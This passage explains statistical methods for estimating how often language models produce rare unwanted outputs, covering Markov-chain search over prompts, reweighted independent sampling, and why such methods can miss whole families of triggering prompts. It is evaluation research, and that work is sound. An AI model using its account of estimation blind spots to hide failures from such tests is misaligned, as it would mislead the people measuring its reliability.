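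If a family of triggering prompts makes up one in 5,000 of the random prompts, the first 1,000 will include none of the family 82% of the time. The chains can still find it later, but they can't stop at any prompt whose answer is too short. If only such prompts lie between a chain and the family, the chain has to jump across them in one step. If no chain finds the family, the estimate will be too low.

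Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct random sampling in four settings, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. This is better evidence than agreement among chains, because independent random prompts can't get trapped. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons. Using a different distribution of prompts shifted their estimates by up to a factor of 100, but that is because it changed the quantity being estimated, not because of sampling error.

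Methods without a chain can also miss families of failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of trial runs to learn which inputs are likely to cause failures, then draws independent inputs from the learned distribution and reweights them. Independent draws have no barrier to cross, but if the trial runs reveal only one kind of failure, the method may rarely sample the others. Most of its estimates of the failure rate would then be too low.

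The same caution applies to chains over a model's responses. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) rewrite the endings of children's stories to estimate how often a small model writes text that is very hard to read. They note that the chain is guaranteed to sample the right distribution only if it runs for enough steps.

A literature search found no measured barrier between two families of prompts that trigger the same behaviour. Estimates of zero don't show that such barriers exist, because triggers can be hard to find for other reasons. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No feasible search can find an input that gives a particular hash, although the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.
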